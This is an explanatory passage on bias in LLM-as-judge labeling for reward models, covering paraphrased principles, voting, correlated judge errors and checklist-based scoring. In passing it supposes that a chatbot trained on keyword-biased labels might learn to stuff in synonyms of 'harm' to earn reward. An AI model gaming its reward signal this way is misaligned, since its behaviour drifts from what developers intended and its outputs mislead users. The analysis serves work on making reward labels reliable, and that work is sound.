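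Comparing the wordings can't reveal the shared bias, because it is the same in all of them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats different versions of a prompt as independently distorted measurements of one underlying quality. If every version distorts the measurement in the same direction, such a model's estimate of quality will include the distortion. To find the shared bias, a developer needs an outside standard, such as human labels on some of the same pairs.

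The wording-specific part is easier to estimate, but doing so requires more than a few wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes holding the responses fixed and paraphrasing the scoring instruction, and warns that three phrasings give an imprecise estimate. If three wordings have a measured standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.10 to 1.26. With 16 wordings and the same measured standard deviation, it narrows to about 0.15 to 0.31. Both intervals assume the biases are normally distributed.

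### One wording per comparison, or all of them?

A developer with 16 wordings can draw one at random for each comparison or run the labeler with all 16 and average the probabilities. Both methods have the same expected bias, because the expected value of a randomly drawn label is the average of the 16 labels. Over a large dataset, random drawing uses each wording about equally often, so none has much more influence than another.

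Drawing paraphrases at random turns the wording-specific part of a systematic shift into a random one. Suppose one wording favors responses with warnings and another favors responses without them. Each still biases the labels it produces, but the reward model learns from both sets, so the opposite biases cancel in its scores. The individual labels are still noisy, but a reward model can tolerate a fair amount of random noise.

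Averaging the log-odds across all 16 wordings removes much of that noise before training. If each wording's leftover effect on a pair has a standard deviation of 0.4 log-odds and the effects are independent, averaging reduces it to 0.1. But labeling Bai and colleagues' comparisons this way would take about 2.9 million runs of the labeler instead of 182,831. A developer who can do that many runs might do better to label new pairs with one wording each, since new pairs also train the reward model on new situations.

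Averaging repeated runs of one prompt, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) does with eight scores for each response, reduces only decoding noise.

#### Voting and filtering can strengthen a shared bias

If the labels are hard, the developer might take a majority vote over the wordings. Suppose two responses are equally good, and under each wording the labeler has a 55% chance of picking the one that echoes the principle. If the 15 votes are otherwise independent, the echoing response wins the majority 65% of the time. The fitted reward bonus for echoing the principle then rises from 0.20 to about 0.6.

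Voting across paraphrases enlarges the bias in the labels because it removes random variation that was diluting it. Voting also enlarges the margins for small differences in quality, so the bias doesn't grow relative to quality. But the developer would need a heavier penalty on drift to keep the same balance in training.

Keeping only the pairs on which all wordings agree can have a similar effect. With five wordings and the same 55% lean, all five labels favor the echoing response in 5.0% of ties and the other response in 1.8%. The filter would discard most ties, but 73% of those it kept would be labeled in favor of the echoing response.

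Subasic and colleagues compared several ways of combining a judge's verdicts across paraphrased instructions, using three datasets with human scores. Taking the most common verdict gave a correlation with human scores of 0.44 to 0.47, and averaging the verdicts gave 0.54 to 0.55. Requiring more than half of the verdicts to agree gave the highest correlation, 0.55 to 0.63.

That advantage may come from leaving out difficult items. When the researchers used the average for items without enough agreement, the correlation fell to between 0.51 and 0.61, which was lower than with plain averaging on two of the three datasets. These figures compare ways of pooling with each other, so they don't show how much pooling improves on a single wording.

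### Why paraphrases may share a bias

Developers will often ask a language model to write the paraphrases, and one model's paraphrases may resemble each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models gave strikingly similar outputs on open-ended tasks. If a model always uses formal phrasing, and formal phrasing makes the labeler favor cautious responses, all its paraphrases will bias the labels in that direction.

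A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the biases of n wordings have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth this many independent wordings:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the biases of 16 wordings have a correlation of 0.5, the wordings are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The standard deviation of the average bias is then about 0.15, instead of the 0.05 it would be if all 16 were independent. Even with unlimited paraphrases, it couldn't fall below 0.14. The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, because nobody has measured it for paraphrased principles.

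Paraphrases can also share a bias because they keep the same key word. The hypothetical labeler in the earlier example of echo bias added 0.3 to the log-odds for each word that a response shared with the principle. The table shows the average bonus if this labeler used the 16 principles from 2022 and counted related forms, such as "harmless" and "harmful", as matches for "harm".

| Word in the response | Principles that contain a form of it | Average bonus |
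|---|---|---|
| harm | 12 of 16 | 0.23 |
| ethical | 6 of 16 | 0.11 |
| polite | 3 of 16 | 0.06 |
| cordial | 1 of 16 | 0.02 |

Drawing paraphrases at random nearly eliminates the bonus for "cordial" but leaves three quarters of the bonus for "harm". The good-for-humanity constitution has the same problem, because seven of its nine principles contain "humanity" and the other two contain "human".

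The developer could vary the key word deliberately. If "harm", "hurt", "injure" and "damage" each appeared in a quarter of the wordings, the bonus for each word would fall to 0.075. But a response that used all four would still gain 0.3, so the chatbot might learn to add synonyms. The replacements for "harm" also differ slightly in meaning, which could change what the principle requires.

### Using several labelers

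Another option is to combine labels from different language models. This should cancel many of the flips that rewording causes, because in Weng and colleagues' policy experiment, different judges mostly flipped on different records. But different models also make many of the same mistakes, and combining their labels doesn't remove these shared mistakes.

Kohli measured this overlap with nine judges from seven model families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for wordings, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

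On 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, the figure was 2.0. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of these pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge, though a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge is best. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%.

Kohli also reworded the instruction for the whole panel on the sentence task, and the effective number barely changed, from 2.18 to 2.17, so the overlap in errors wasn't specific to one wording. He didn't combine labels from different wordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have helped.

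Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave five small models two prompts each. One prompt asked for a choice between two responses, and the other asked for ratings before the choice. Together, the resulting ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were just as correlated between judges with different prompts as between judges with the same prompt, even though the prompts differed far more than paraphrases do.

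*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, likewise found that a new prompt added little compared with a new model family. Its 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of judges from one family would be equivalent to fewer than two independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so pooling can help even when the effective number of votes is low.

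More accurate labelers can share more of their remaining errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Combining six frontier models with the five small ones raised the equivalent number of independent votes to 3.8, but the majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

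On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Judging these pairs is closer to what a labeler does when applying a constitution, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

These correlations don't measure bias directly. Judges can make the same mistake because they all favor longer responses, because an item is difficult, or because the reference label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues also show that a bias limited to a few judges can make majority votes less reliable while lowering the average correlation. To check a panel for echo bias, a developer must still sort its errors by the number of shared words.

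*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) comes closer to measuring the shared part. It compares language models' ratings with people's and expresses the disagreement as an angle, which is zero if the two sets of ratings follow the same pattern. Averaging five judges instead of one reduced the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees. But the average was approaching the pattern the models shared, which differed from the human pattern on subjective criteria. Adding similar judges would therefore make the ratings steadier without removing the difference.

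Most of the benefit comes from the first few labelers. In Kohli's experiment, five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that two judges were enough to reduce bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity, and going beyond three helped only slightly. Using several labelers can reduce random shifts and biases specific to one model, but not biases the models share.

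### Learning how to combine judges

A developer can give more weight to better judges instead of counting every vote equally. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern without knowing the right answers. The best stable result closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Weights based on error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on pairs of chatbot responses, but did worse than a simple majority vote on another task.

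*CARE* (2026) warns that biases can compound when developers combine many judges, and proposes a method for modeling the influences that judges share. Kohli cites an error reduction of up to 25% for an earlier version, but argues that any such method is limited by how little independent information the judges provide.

A more flexible approach is to train a small model to predict an overall preference score from the judges' scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten judges, each of which scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The small model explained 57.8% of the variation in preferences, compared with 49.8% for a plain average of the judges' scores.

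The researchers then distorted the judges' scores to imitate the effects of new prompts, for example by making judges more generous. The plain average explained up to 40% less of the variation than before, while the trained combination stayed fairly stable. This is good evidence that training can correct for changes in strictness. But the distortions kept each judge's ranking of the responses, so none of them gave a judge a new preference for a feature such as shared words.

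The method also depends on the labels used to train it. With random noise in 30% of the training data, it still explained more than half of the variation. When the researchers made the labels in half of the training data consistently too high or too low, it explained less than 40%. The preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a student and a professor, so even the undistorted labels may have contained some of that model's biases. Training on labels from people could also reduce a shared bias, provided those people didn't share it and the small model had information about the feature.

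### Fixing the criteria in advance

A developer can also avoid repeated interpretation of the principle by turning it into a fixed checklist. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* does this for written scoring rubrics with a method called RULERS, which has three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of each score and rules for evidence. The program stores this specification and uses it unchanged for every text.
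2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. The program checks the evidence where it can.
3. A statistical model converts the results into a score, using up to 200 texts that people have already scored.

RULERS agreed with human scores better than the alternatives in most tests. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, agreement on student essays was 0.71 with RULERS and 0.46 when the judge applied the original rubric directly, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adjusting the direct scores to match human ones raised their agreement to 0.54, so the adjustment alone didn't produce the whole gain.

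The fixed specification seems to contribute less than the complete system. When the researchers let the judge interpret the original rubric each time but kept the other stages, agreement on the essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68. It also fell on the other three datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07. Several of these differences are small relative to their margins of error.

As mentioned earlier, RULERS is relatively stable under paraphrased rubrics, but its errors could still lean in one direction. The researchers acknowledge that the checklist may preserve ambiguities in the original rubric. The checklist can also introduce its own bias, because it is one particular wording. Keeping it fixed prevents random changes in interpretation, but the judge applies it to every text, so any bias in it affects all the scores.

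The final adjustment can correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient. Its last step matches the spread of human scores without reversing the order of any two responses, so it can't correct a preference for the wrong response. The statistical model before that step can change the order by giving some criteria more weight, but it relies on the judge's checklist results. If the judge marks "avoids harm" as present whenever a response contains the word "harm", the model can give that item less weight but can't identify which responses deserved the mark.
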